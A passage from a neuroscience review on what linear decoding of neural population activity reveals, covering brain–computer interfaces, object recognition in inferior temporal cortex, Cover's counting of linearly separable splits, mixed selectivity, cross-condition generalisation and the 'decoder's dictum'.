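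Accurate decoding also does not show what the cells are for. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* uses the population vector but favours explaining the same activity as a dynamical system, in which activity at one moment drives activity at the next. Tuning to direction could then be a by-product of the process that generates the movement.

### Brain–computer interfaces

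A decoder applied moment by moment can track a whole movement. *Motor cortical activity during drawing movements* reports that the population vector traced the path of monkeys' hands as they drew spirals. It led the hand by a longer interval where the curve was tighter.

Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz (2002), in *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, used a population vector from only about 18 cells to control a cursor for reaching in a three-dimensional virtual environment. The 1988 estimates needed far more cells, roughly 150, to stabilize. One difference is that an animal that sees the cursor can correct its path, and with practice can learn to produce activity that suits the decoder. A working interface is therefore weaker evidence about the natural code than an equally accurate decoder of ordinary reaches.

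Neither that nor linearity matters much to engineers. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) compared 11 methods on three sets of recordings. The table gives R² on held-out data for a plain linear decoder and for a long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information forward in time.

| Animal and area | Neurons | Decoded variable | Linear R² | Network R² |
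|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey, motor cortex | 164 | Cursor velocity | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Monkey, somatosensory cortex | 52 | Cursor velocity | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Rat, hippocampus | 46 | Position on a platform | 0.35 | 0.62 |

In each case the network explained more than 40 percent of the variance that the linear decoder left unexplained. The gap was largest in the hippocampus, plausibly because many cells there fire only when the rat is in a particular spot. Their rates don't rise steadily from one side of the platform to the other, so a weighted sum of 46 of them gives a patchy estimate of position. A decoder that first fitted a map of where each cell fires, then chose the position that best explained the spikes, did almost as well as the neural networks in the hippocampus but very badly in the other two areas.

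Speech devices have moved furthest from linear decoding. In 2023, Willett and colleagues used electrodes in the cortex to decode the attempted speech of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes paralysis. Their device produced 62 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and about one word in four was wrong. A recurrent neural network converted her brain activity into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model then picked out likely sentences. In 2024, Card and colleagues used a similar design with 256 electrodes to decode 97.5 percent of words correctly for a man with the same disease. In 2025, Wairagkar and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to synthesise a voice directly from brain activity.

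The accuracy of these devices is weak evidence about the format of the neural code, because a flexible network may do the processing itself, as it would when decoding a face from the retina. The language model may also raise the score. If the neural signal leaves "bat" and "pat" equally likely, the model may use the rest of the sentence to choose between them, so the score partly measures how predictable English is. Glaser and colleagues point out that when a decoder includes prior knowledge about the decoded variable, its output mixes that knowledge with the information in the neurons.

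A high-performing decoder is still useful as a benchmark. If a linear decoder does much worse than a good nonlinear one on the same data, as in the hippocampus, then the hypothesis of a linear code is incomplete. If the two do equally well, the hypothesis gains some support, provided the nonlinear decoder had enough data to show an advantage.

### Untangling

Recognising an object with a weighted sum is hard because the same object produces a different image whenever it moves, turns or changes size. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe the problem geometrically. The retina sends signals to the brain through about a million cells, so each image is a point in a space with about a million axes, one per cell. As a face turns, its point moves along a curve, and all the images that the face can produce form a curved surface, which they call the object's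 manifold. Another face's manifold need not touch the first, but in the retina the two are like sheets of paper crumpled together, and no flat boundary separates them. The retina's signals contain the information that distinguishes the faces, but a weighted sum of those signals can't extract it.

A toy retina with four light detectors in a ring shows why. One object is a pair of adjacent dots, which can light detectors 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1. The other is a pair of dots with a gap between them, which can light 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. If each object appears equally often in each of its positions, every detector is lit half the time for either object, so any linear decoder has the same average output for both. No linear decoder can therefore separate the objects perfectly, because its outputs would have to be above a cut-off for one object and below it for the other, which would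 make the averages differ.

A second stage can untangle the objects. It has four units, each of which responds only if two particular neighbouring detectors are both lit. The adjacent pair always activates exactly one of these units and the pair with a gap activates none, so the sum of the four responses separates the objects perfectly.

DiCarlo and Cox argue that the visual pathway does something similar in steps, from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to IT, at roughly 20 milliseconds per stage. In their illustration with images of two faces, the manifolds are tangled in the pixels and in a simulated V1, but untangled in a simulated IT. They gave the simulated IT neurons IT-like tuning by hand, so this simulation shows what untangling would look like but isn't evidence that it happens. They say they don't know how to compute such responses from real images.

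Their account also implies that single neurons don't need to respond to an object from every angle and at every size. Cells with only limited tolerance to these changes can together flatten the manifolds and line them up, so that one weighted sum gives the object's identity and another gives its pose. In the toy example, which of the four units responds shows where the adjacent pair is. The textbook ideal was a cell that responds to one object however it is seen, but a population of such cells would shrink each manifold to a point and lose the object's pose and position.

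### Reading objects from inferior temporal cortex

The main evidence available to DiCarlo and Cox came from *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Hung, Kreiman and colleagues, 2005). Two macaques passively viewed 77 grey-scale objects in eight groups, such as human faces, vehicles and food. Using activity from 256 recording sites, most of which mixed the spikes of several neurons, a linear decoder identified the group on 94 percent of single presentations (chance was 12.5 percent) and the exact object on 72 percent (chance was 1.3 percent). With only 12.5 milliseconds of activity, in which a site produced 0.18 spikes on average, the decoder identified the group with 70 percent accuracy.

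These scores test only the weakest kind of generalisation, to new presentations of pictures used in training. Hung and colleagues also ran two harder tests. When they trained the decoder on 70 percent of the pictures and tested it on the rest, accuracy on the groups fell only slightly. When they trained it on objects at one size and position and tested it at others, accuracy fell by less than 10 percent. Objects could also be decoded from a simulated V1 population, but this decoding did not generalise across positions. With more than 64 sites, nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. The researchers recorded the sites one after another and combined them as if they were independent, so the decoder could not use noise shared between neurons.

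Good decoding from IT doesn't show that a weighted sum of IT activity resembles what the animal does when it recognises something. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, set a stricter standard, under which a good model should also do better on the tasks that people find easier.

The researchers made 5,760 images of 64 objects on unrelated natural backgrounds, varying the objects' size, position and pose. They used these images to build 64 tests, such as telling cars from other things, or one face from seven others. The 104 people who took the tests saw each image for a tenth of a second, and their scores ranged from nearly perfect to barely above chance. Two macaques saw images from the same set while the researchers recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, the area that provides most of IT's input. For each test,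 the researchers trained linear decoders on some images and scored them on others. They then measured the rank correlation between the decoders' scores and the human scores across the 64 tests.

One person's pattern of scores typically correlated at 0.93 with that of the whole group. Decoders using 128 IT sites had correlations within the range found for individual people. Majaj and colleagues tried 944 combinations of area, time window, decoder and other choices, and none based on V4 or simulated V1 reached that range. V4 decoders did better than people on some easy tests and much worse on tests with large changes of view, so adding neurons could not fix the mismatch. In another 32 tests, with every object at the centre of the image, the correlation with human scores was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4.

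The comparison with V4 is the most persuasive part of the study because it used the same images, decoders and number of sites. A decoder that would work on any visual area therefore can't explain why decoding from IT succeeded.

Matching the pattern of human scores took about 100 sites, but Majaj and colleagues estimated that matching the level of those scores on a single viewing would take about 60,000 single neurons. They extrapolated to 529 sites with responses averaged over many viewings, doubled that number because most sites mixed several neurons, and multiplied by 60 to make up for the averaging. The estimate is far below the roughly 10 million neurons that send signals out of IT, but it is an extrapolation from 168 sites. The match also concerns average accuracy on each test, so a model could pass and still make errors on different images from the ones that confuse people. The comparison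 is also between species, since the neurons came from animals and the scores from people.

### A variable on a ring

Category labels and cursor speeds suit a linear decoder because they can be laid out along a line, but head direction is circular. Rats and mice have cells that fire when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. As the animal turns through a full circle, the activity pattern must return to where it started, so it traces a closed loop in activity space.

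Suppose that the cells have the same cosine tuning as in the motor cortex, equal in strength and with evenly spread preferred directions. Expanding the cosine gives

r = b + (k cos φ) cos θ + (k sin φ) sin θ

Each cell's rate is a constant plus a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, so the activity patterns form a circle in a plane, however many cells there are. Linear decoders can recover both cos θ and sin θ exactly.

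A linear decoder cannot recover the angle θ itself. If we number directions from −180 to 180 degrees, with 0 straight ahead, and the animal faces every direction equally often, the best linear decoder of θ outputs about 115 sin θ degrees. It gives 57 degrees when the head is at either 30 or 150 degrees, and 0 when the head points either straight ahead or directly behind. Its R² is still 0.61, so a researcher who saw only the score might report a success.

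Real head-direction cells have narrower tuning than a cosine, and a weighted sum of many narrow responses can follow the angle closely around most of the circle. But it must fail near the point where the label jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. Headings of 179 and −179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart and produce almost the same activity, so any weighted sum with moderate weights gives them almost the same output, even though their labels differ by 358 degrees. Decoding the sine and cosine separately avoids this problem, but calculating the angle from them is a nonlinear step. The population vector uses the same approach for reaches in a plane, with two coordinates that are linear in the firing rates and a direction calculated nonlinearly from them.

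A variable can be linearly decodable without being represented along one line. It is linearly decodable if some weighted sum of the neurons' activity predicts it, and represented along one line if changing it always moves the activity pattern in the same direction. Suppose an animal turns its head only between −90 and 90 degrees. With cosine tuning, the best linear decoder of the angle has an R² of 0.985. But the activity follows half a circle, and at 90 degrees, a small turn moves it at right angles to the decoder's direction. Pushing the activity along the decoder's direction at that point would take it off the circle, to a pattern that no heading produces.

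A linear decoder can therefore score very well even when the code is strongly curved. This matters for artificial networks too, since some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. To find the curve, researchers have to examine the shape of the activity as well as the score. Chaudhuri and colleagues did this in 2019 with head-direction cells in mice. Without using the measured head angle, they found that the activity formed a ring, which was also present during REM sleep.

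### Chosen variables and missing failures

Unlike most decoding work, that study didn't require researchers to choose a variable in advance. Researchers usually choose one they already expect the area to carry, and failed attempts are less likely to be published. We therefore can't infer from the published successes what share of all variables is linearly decodable from an area.

There are about 7.6 × 10²² ways to divide 77 objects into two groups, and Hung and colleagues reported on a handful of sensible ones. When they sorted the objects into random groups, decoding accuracy was substantially worse, so sensible groups have some advantage over arbitrary ones in IT. This may not hold in the prefrontal cortex, where many neurons have mixed selectivity and even arbitrary groupings can be linearly decodable.

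Researchers also choose the label for a decoded variable, and a decoder trained to pick out animals may be relying on shape. Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership*, concluded that shape similarity explained the structure of a population of IT neurons better than category did.

Some variables, including the direction of a reach and the category of an object, can be decoded linearly from particular brain areas with high accuracy. For objects, the decoders are also accurate on new pictures, while decoders tested in the same way on an earlier visual area are not. This is good evidence that brains put some information into a format that a weighted sum can extract.

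A linear decoder can succeed on a variable that the animal has never learned to use. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* found that a linear decoder of 510 IT sites in untrained monkeys could tell four-letter English words from nonsense strings with 76 percent accuracy, on strings it had not seen. A decoder of 277 V4 sites reached 57 percent. Baboons trained on the task had a median score of 72 percent, and the IT decoder's pattern of errors was about as close to theirs as one baboon's was to the others'. The nonsense strings all had one vowel and three consonants, so the decoder may have relied partly on the mix of letters. Either way, the monkeys had never learned to read and were rewarded only for keeping their eyes still.

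## When is linear decodability a sign of organised structure?

The monkeys had not been taught to read, yet a decoder could tell words from nonsense using their IT activity. This may be because any large population of neurons lets a linear decoder make a great many distinctions, useful or not. If so, decoding one of them successfully is weak evidence about how the area organises its activity. The number of possible distinctions can be counted exactly, and neuroscientists also have a stricter test for organised structure, which disorderly codes usually fail.

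### Counting the splits

Take P stimuli, each with a fixed activity pattern in a space of N dimensions. There are 2^P ways to label every stimulus either A or B. A linear decoder can reproduce a labelling, or split, if a flat boundary has all the As on one side and all the Bs on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives a formula for the number of such splits, which several earlier mathematicians had proved in other forms. For a decoder with a constant term, it is

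2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. The formula holds if the points are in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line, and in three dimensions that no four lie on a plane. Points that do line up allow fewer splits, according to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026), and *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the same formula as an upper limit for any set of points.

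*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) sets out the proof, which adds one point at a time. Suppose we know the number of possible splits of the first P points, and we add another point. For some splits, we can move the boundary until it passes through the new point without changing the side of any other point. Shifting the boundary slightly then puts the new point on either side, so one old split becomes two. Every other old split yields only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of splits that double is the count for P points in N−1 dimensions. The new total is the old count plus that number, and repeating the step gives the formula.

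The number of splits a linear decoder can make grows quickly with N, the number of neurons. If there are no more stimuli than the decoder has adjustable numbers (N weights and a constant), it can make every split. With twice that many stimuli, it can make exactly half. A decoder reading 100 neurons can therefore make every split of 101 stimuli and half the splits of 202. The proportion drops sharply, from more than 99.99 percent with 150 stimuli to about 0.1 percent with 250.

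However, a decoder can fit a split without learning a rule. Cover also calculated how often the training points determine the label of a new one. With 100 neurons and 202 stimuli, a new stimulus is undetermined for almost nine in ten of the possible splits, because boundaries that fit all 202 labels can disagree about which side it falls on. Cover's calculation assumes random labels and doesn't account for how real categories cluster. If a decoder predicts new stimuli well, the patterns must have some organisation that random labels lack.

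The formula also doesn't account for noise. Hung and colleagues had more recording sites than objects, so if the average response patterns to the objects were in general position, a flat boundary could separate them into any two groups. But a boundary that barely separates the averages will misclassify many single trials, which may be why their decoders did worse on random groups.

### Four stimuli and a third neuron

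Suppose an animal sees a square or a diamond, coloured blue or green. One neuron responds only to colour and another only to shape. A third responds to their product, which is positive for blue squares and green diamonds and negative for the other two. Measured from each neuron's average, the responses are:

| Stimulus | Neuron 1 (colour) | Neuron 2 (shape) | Neuron 3 (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
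| Blue square | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Blue diamond | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Green square | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Green diamond | −1 | −1 | +1 |

With the first two neurons, the patterns are the corners of a square in a plane. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 splits. The two missing splits both put the blue square and the green diamond in one group and the blue diamond and the green square in the other, and differ only in which group gets which label. This distinction is called exclusive-or (XOR), meaning "one or the other but not both", because the blue diamond and the green square each have exactly one of the properties "blue" and "square". Neurons 1 and 2 both average zero over each group, so no weighted sum of them can separate the groups, as with the two tangled objects in the toy retina.

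The third neuron lifts two corners of the square and lowers the other two, which makes a tetrahedron. The number of linearly separable splits is now 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, so a linear decoder can make every possible split, and neuron 3 alone is enough to decode XOR.

A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to a combination of variables. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, call the selectivity linear if the response is a weighted sum of the variables and nonlinear otherwise. Replacing neuron 3 with one that responds to colour plus shape would only tilt the square, so a linear decoder still couldn't compute XOR. A nonlinear neuron can make XOR decodable without computing the exact product of colour and shape. For example, if neuron 3 fires one spike for a blue square and none for the other stimuli, then four times its response, minus the responses of neurons 1 and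 2, minus 1, equals the product for all four stimuli.

A neuron like that is easy to build, because it only has to add a colour input to a shape input and fire when the total passes a threshold. Tye and colleagues trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network whose intermediate units had random connections to the inputs. Those units had mixed selectivity without any learning, and a weighted sum of their outputs could separate categories that a weighted sum of the inputs could not. XOR can therefore be linearly decodable from a layer that nobody trained to compute it.

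More neurons don't always add more dimensions. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) point out in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that the neurons' nonlinear responses must also differ from one another. A thousand neurons that all prefer the same combination add only one dimension.

### Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

In 2013, researchers used this way of counting to study the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and following rules. Two monkeys saw two objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise the sequence, and in others reproduce it by looking at the objects in turn. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test make 24 conditions, which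 can be assigned to two classes in 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways.

Many of the 237 recorded neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One, for instance, responded to a particular first object, but more strongly in recognition blocks. The researchers estimated how many of the splits a linear decoder could make on held-out trials and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. When they enlarged the population with extra neurons, made by swapping the object labels on recorded responses, the dimensionality approached its maximum of 24. Simulated neurons with matching noise that each responded to one variable gave a dimensionality below 8.

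The researchers then compared correct trials with errors in the recall task, using 121 neurons. Dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and dropped sharply on errors. Yet a decoder could identify the two objects equally well on both kinds of trial, so the monkeys' mistakes did not come from forgetting the objects. The drop remained after the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part instead.

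This links nonlinear mixing to performance, but it doesn't show that a loss of mixing causes errors. The researchers suggest that nonlinear responses are more sensitive to influences outside the task, so distraction might both cause a monkey's mistake and lower the dimensionality of its neural activity.

If nearly every split of the conditions is linearly decodable, a researcher who successfully decodes one learns almost nothing about that split in particular.

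### Leaving out whole conditions

Ordinary held-out testing scores a decoder on new trials of the task conditions it was trained on. A stricter test scores it on conditions that were left out of training. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) average this score over the possible ways of choosing which conditions to leave out, and call it cross-condition generalisation performance. They say a variable is in an "abstract" format if the score is higher than random patterns would produce.

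With the four stimuli, we can train a decoder to tell blue from green using only squares and test it on diamonds. Let neuron 3 respond with strength g, so that its responses are +g and −g. The line from the green square to the blue square runs in the direction (1, 0, g), and the decoder uses these numbers as its weights. Its outputs are

- squares: 1 + g² for blue, −(1 + g²) for green
- diamonds: 1 − g² for blue, −(1 − g²) for green

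If g is 0, the four patterns of activity form a square. Going from green to blue moves the activity in the same direction for both shapes, so the decoder works as well on diamonds as on squares. If g is 1, the patterns form a tetrahedron with equal edges, and both diamonds lie on the decoder's boundary, so it performs at chance on them. Random patterns across many neurons behave in much the same way, because they are all about equally far apart. In both cases, the direction from green to blue among squares is unrelated to the direction among diamonds.

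Between these extremes, the code can do both. The table shows how far the patterns lie from the relevant boundary. A larger distance means more protection from noise, and a negative distance means the pattern is on the wrong side.

| Strength of neuron 3 (g) | XOR | Colour, trained on squares and tested on diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.34 |

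At g = 0.5, a linear decoder can make every split, and a decoder for colour still generalises. Bernardi and colleagues call this arrangement a distorted square, and they found in simulations that a wide range of distortions combine these two advantages.

### Context in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex

Bernardi and colleagues looked for such codes in 1,378 neurons from two monkeys. They recorded in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for all four images switched without warning, and so did the reward for two of them. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys usually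 responded correctly to images they had not yet seen since the switch. This suggests that they kept track of two contexts rather than relearning each image separately.

Two contexts with four images each make eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. Just before an image appeared, decoders could tell the two groups apart for almost all divisions in every area. Very few divisions generalised across conditions. Those that did included context and whether the previous trial was rewarded, in all three areas, and the previous action, in the two prefrontal areas. The previous action could also be decoded from the hippocampus, but it did not generalise there.

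The results of the two tests differed most clearly after the image came on. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, ordinary decoding of context was about 90 percent accurate, while cross-condition generalisation was at chance. A researcher who used only ordinary decoding would have found a strong context signal but missed that it took a different form in different conditions.

Generalisation for context was also lower when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decoding accuracy, which did not change significantly. But decoding accuracy still fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, which is not much less, and those estimates were about three times as uncertain. The data link generalisation to performance, but they don't show that ordinary decoding is unrelated to it.

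The test conditions are also new only to the decoder, since the monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a code that generalises for a decoder would also help the animal in a situation that is new to it.

Animals that perform a task equally well can represent it differently. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024, *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*) studied two monkeys that had to repeat or change their previous choice according to one of four visual cues. While the cue was on the screen, decoding of the cue's shape generalised in one monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but decoding of the rule did not. In the other monkey, the rule generalised and the shape did not. This difference led the researchers to re-examine the monkeys' behaviour, and they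 found matching differences in reaction times. The task alone therefore does not determine the structure that this test detects.

### Scores below chance

A decoder can also do consistently worse than guessing in the left-out conditions. At g = 2 in the table, the decoder labels every blue diamond green and every green diamond blue. The diamonds still carry information about colour, but blue and green are swapped along the decoder's direction, so reversing the decoder's answers would make them all correct.

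Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, found an inverted axis of this kind. They recorded 726 neurons in 21 people who had electrodes in the hippocampus for epilepsy monitoring. Participants used a joystick to chase fleeing prey around a screen, with two prey to choose between on many trials. The researchers estimated how each neuron's firing depended on the position of each character, then trained a decoder to tell left from right using the participant's own position.

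The decoder scored 0.73 for the position of the prey that the participant eventually caught and 0.32 for the other, where chance was 0.5. Both scores were far outside the range that shuffled labels produced. Chericoni and colleagues compare the maps for oneself and for the uncaught prey to photographic negatives. One reason for caution is that a hunter ends up close to the prey being chased, so their positions are related. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of these positions, and any error in that separation could contribute to the pattern.

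An area can produce an inverted score for a variable without encoding that variable. Suppose a population contains only product neurons. Among squares, a positive response means blue, so a decoder trained on squares learns to label positive responses as blue. Among diamonds, a positive response means green, so the decoder gets every one wrong. It has learned XOR, which coincides with colour as long as the shape stays the same. We would therefore expect an area specialised in XOR to give below-chance scores for both colour and shape.

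### Learning XOR from scratch

Most studies of mixed selectivity record from animals that already know the task, so they can't show how the code developed. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques for about five weeks, starting on the first day the animals encountered an XOR rule. On each trial, the monkey saw a blue or green disc and then a square or a diamond. Blue followed by a square, or green followed by a diamond, led to a reward, and the other two combinations didn't. The square or diamond was also either narrow or wide, but its width was irrelevant to the task.

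The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. Looking away ended the trial early. Over the weeks, they looked away more and more often on trials that would bring no reward, compared with trials that would, which showed what they had learned.

The researchers recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. They advanced the electrodes before every session to sample new cells, then grouped the sessions into four learning stages and pooled the data from the two animals. In the first stage, they could linearly decode colour, shape and XOR. By the fourth, decoding had worsened for colour, shape and the irrelevant width, but not for XOR. Average accuracy over all 35 ways of splitting the eight conditions into two equal groups also fell, so the code had lost dimensions that the task did not require.

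An encoding model showed the same change in single neurons. For each neuron, Wójcik and colleagues fitted one weight for colour, one for shape and one for their product (XOR), which together place the neuron at a point in three-dimensional space. Early in learning, the researchers could not distinguish the cloud of neurons from a random, ball-shaped one. Late in learning, the cloud stretched along the XOR axis and had moved significantly towards what the researchers call the minimal model, in which neurons respond only to XOR. They showed mathematically that this arrangement makes XOR easy to decode with the least firing.

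XOR also generalised better across the other variables as learning went on. But in this experiment XOR always matched the coming reward, so the signal could have reflected the expectation of juice or preparation to drink it. A second experiment addressed this by adding two new colours, pink and khaki, which took over the roles of blue and green. The shapes stayed the same, and trials with old and new colours were mixed at random. Once the colour appeared, the monkey could know its role but could not predict a reward until the shape appeared.

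The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish the two roles with one pair of colours and tested it on the other. Its accuracy rose over learning, and by the last stage it was about as high as that of a decoder trained and tested on the same pair. The roles themselves were equally decodable throughout, but the format in which neurons encoded them changed. Early on, a neuron's preference between the old colours did not predict its preference between the new ones (correlation −0.15), but by the end it did (0.37). Meanwhile, it became harder to decode whether a colour belonged to the old or new pair.

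From the first stage onward, XOR decoding generalised to the new colours. Wójcik and colleagues attribute this to the familiar shapes, but XOR still coincided with reward in this experiment. The slower change in the colour code is therefore better evidence of an abstract format.

In the first stage, the neurons mainly distinguished new colours from old ones, which the researchers interpret as a response to novelty. Their selectivity became random in the second stage, then moved towards the minimal model in the third and fourth.

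The study used only two animals, and some of its effects are modest, such as the fall in colour decoding (one-sided p = 0.029). The researchers recorded different neurons from day to day, so nobody knows whether individual cells changed their preferences. They found a similar shift in older recordings from four monkeys, made before and after the monkeys learned to report whether two shapes matched. Matching is also an XOR rule, but in that task it did not coincide with reward.

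### Flexibility against generalisation

Prefrontal activity was high-dimensional in the trained monkeys of the 2013 study, but its dimensionality fell in the monkeys studied by Wójcik and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference. Both objects and the type of test mattered in the memory task, while only one combination mattered in the XOR task. Wójcik and colleagues also note that many earlier experiments taught a task in pieces or kept changing which information was relevant, which could favour a code that keeps all the information available.

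A high-dimensional code suits an animal that doesn't yet know which distinctions matter, because a downstream neuron can learn any of them by adjusting its weights. However, what the neuron learns about blue squares will not carry over to blue diamonds. An orderly code supports fewer distinctions, but a downstream neuron that has learned one can apply it in circumstances where it has had no training.

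Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, quantify this compromise in monkeys choosing between two gambles, one on each side of a screen. Suppose a code represents value along one direction and side along another, and the activity for the two gambles adds together. A decoder could then be used to determine that one gamble is good and the other bad, and that there is one on each side, but not which side the good one is on. Keeping track of the pairing requires some nonlinear mixing, but too much would prevent what is learned about value on the left from applying on the right.

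In their theory, the code is a rectangle with a distortion added at each corner, like the square with a third neuron. As the distortion grows, mixing up the pairs becomes less likely and failing to generalise becomes more likely, but both errors are rare over a range of distortions. In 929 neurons from five brain areas involved in reward, the directions for value on the left and on the right differed in every area but were related in four of them. The code in the fifth, the posterior cingulate cortex, was better suited to keeping the pairs apart, while the code in the ventral striatum was better suited to generalisation.

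Such a code can be high-dimensional by one measure and low-dimensional by another. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, warns that neuroscientists use the word for several different quantities. In the example with three neurons, setting g to 0.1 leaves only 0.5 percent of the variance in the third dimension, so a method that looks for the directions with the most variance would treat the code as two-dimensional. Without noise, a linear decoder could still make all 16 splits.

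Bernardi and colleagues tried both tests on an artificial network, where they knew what the tests should find. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were larger than 4. Linear decoders of the second hidden layer could make all 35 possible splits of the digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 0.96, though the network had been trained to report only two of them. Only the decoders for those two splits generalised to left-out digits better than they would have with random patterns.

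## Does the brain use what a decoder can find?

Most of the 35 splits were irrelevant to the digit network's task, and much of what researchers decode from brains may be just as irrelevant to what the animal does.

### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists treat successful decoding as strong evidence that the activity represents whatever the decoder predicts. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They use "represent" in a modest sense: a pattern represents something if it carries information about it and plays a role in the system because of that information. They reconstruct the case for the dictum from four premises:

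1. Decoding reveals information that is present in neural activity.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be a way to decode it, because the brain has to decode it too.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. Linear decoders are similar enough to the brain's own way of reading its signals to stand in for it.

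If all four premises are true, then any information a linear decoder can extract is in a format the brain can use, which is good evidence that the activity represents that information. Without premise 4, the argument would fail for the same reason that decoding faces from the retina does not show that the retina represents them.

Ritchie and colleagues reject premise 4. A neuron could compute the same weighted sum as the decoder, but it doesn't follow that any neuron does. They call linear decoders "informationally greedy" because training finds whatever combination of responses separates the conditions, whether or not the brain relies on it.

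The main example is the decoding of orientation from fMRI patterns in V1. Single-neuron recordings show clearly that V1 represents orientation, but researchers still disagree about what the decoders pick up. It could be slight orientation biases in individual voxels, a coarser bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. Applying the dictum here leads to the correct conclusion that V1 represents orientation, but the decoding may not be good evidence for it.

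Decoding can also rank areas wrongly. In one fMRI study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and 65 percent from the human counterpart of the middle temporal area (MT). Yet most cells in MT are selective for direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. In another study, fMRI decoders failed to identify individual faces from a part of the monkey brain where single neurons clearly distinguish them.

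These examples count less against decoders of spikes, because neurons receive spikes as input, not blood oxygen levels. But a decoder of spikes can also find information that the brain doesn't use. For example, one could tell words from nonsense using spikes recorded from monkeys that had never learned to read.

The best defence of the dictum is that successful decoding is evidence of representation, though not proof. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an area represents some variable, and that a decoder would succeed 95 percent of the time if it did. If decoders succeed for only 10 percent of the variables the area does not represent, a success raises the probability from 20 to 70 percent, and the dictum is reasonable. If the area has so much mixed selectivity that they succeed for 90 percent of such variables, a success raises the probability only to 21 percent,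 and the dictum is nearly worthless. Stricter tests, such as cross-condition generalisation, make the dictum more reasonable because decoders pass them less often for variables the area does not represent.

Researchers can also check whether decoding tracks behaviour. In an fMRI study by Williams and colleagues, people judged the shapes of objects. Shape could be decoded both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. Decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly only in the later area, where it succeeded on correct trials and failed on errors. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as a hint about which information people used, but point out that an area's activity can correlate with the information that drives behaviour without itself driving behaviour.

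They recommend testing whether the geometry of the activity patterns relates to behaviour in the way a psychological model predicts. For example, people should respond faster when a pattern lies further from the boundary between two categories, and two studies have found that they do. This is better evidence than decoding accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation.

### Changing activity in area MT

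Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing the activity and seeing whether behaviour changes. They have done this most thoroughly with a task in which a monkey watches a patch of flickering dots. Some of the dots move together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appear at random. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. The percentage of dots that move together is called the coherence, and the task is easy at 100 percent and impossible at 0.

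Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, studied MT, where more than 90 percent of neurons respond more strongly to some directions of motion than to others. Neurons with similar preferred directions lie together in columns. The researchers recorded from one neuron while a monkey did the task, then calculated how accurately an observer could judge the direction by comparing that neuron's spike count with that of an imaginary neuron that preferred the opposite direction. The observer would be right 82 percent of the time at a coherence of 4.4 percent, while the monkey needed 6.1 percent to do as well.

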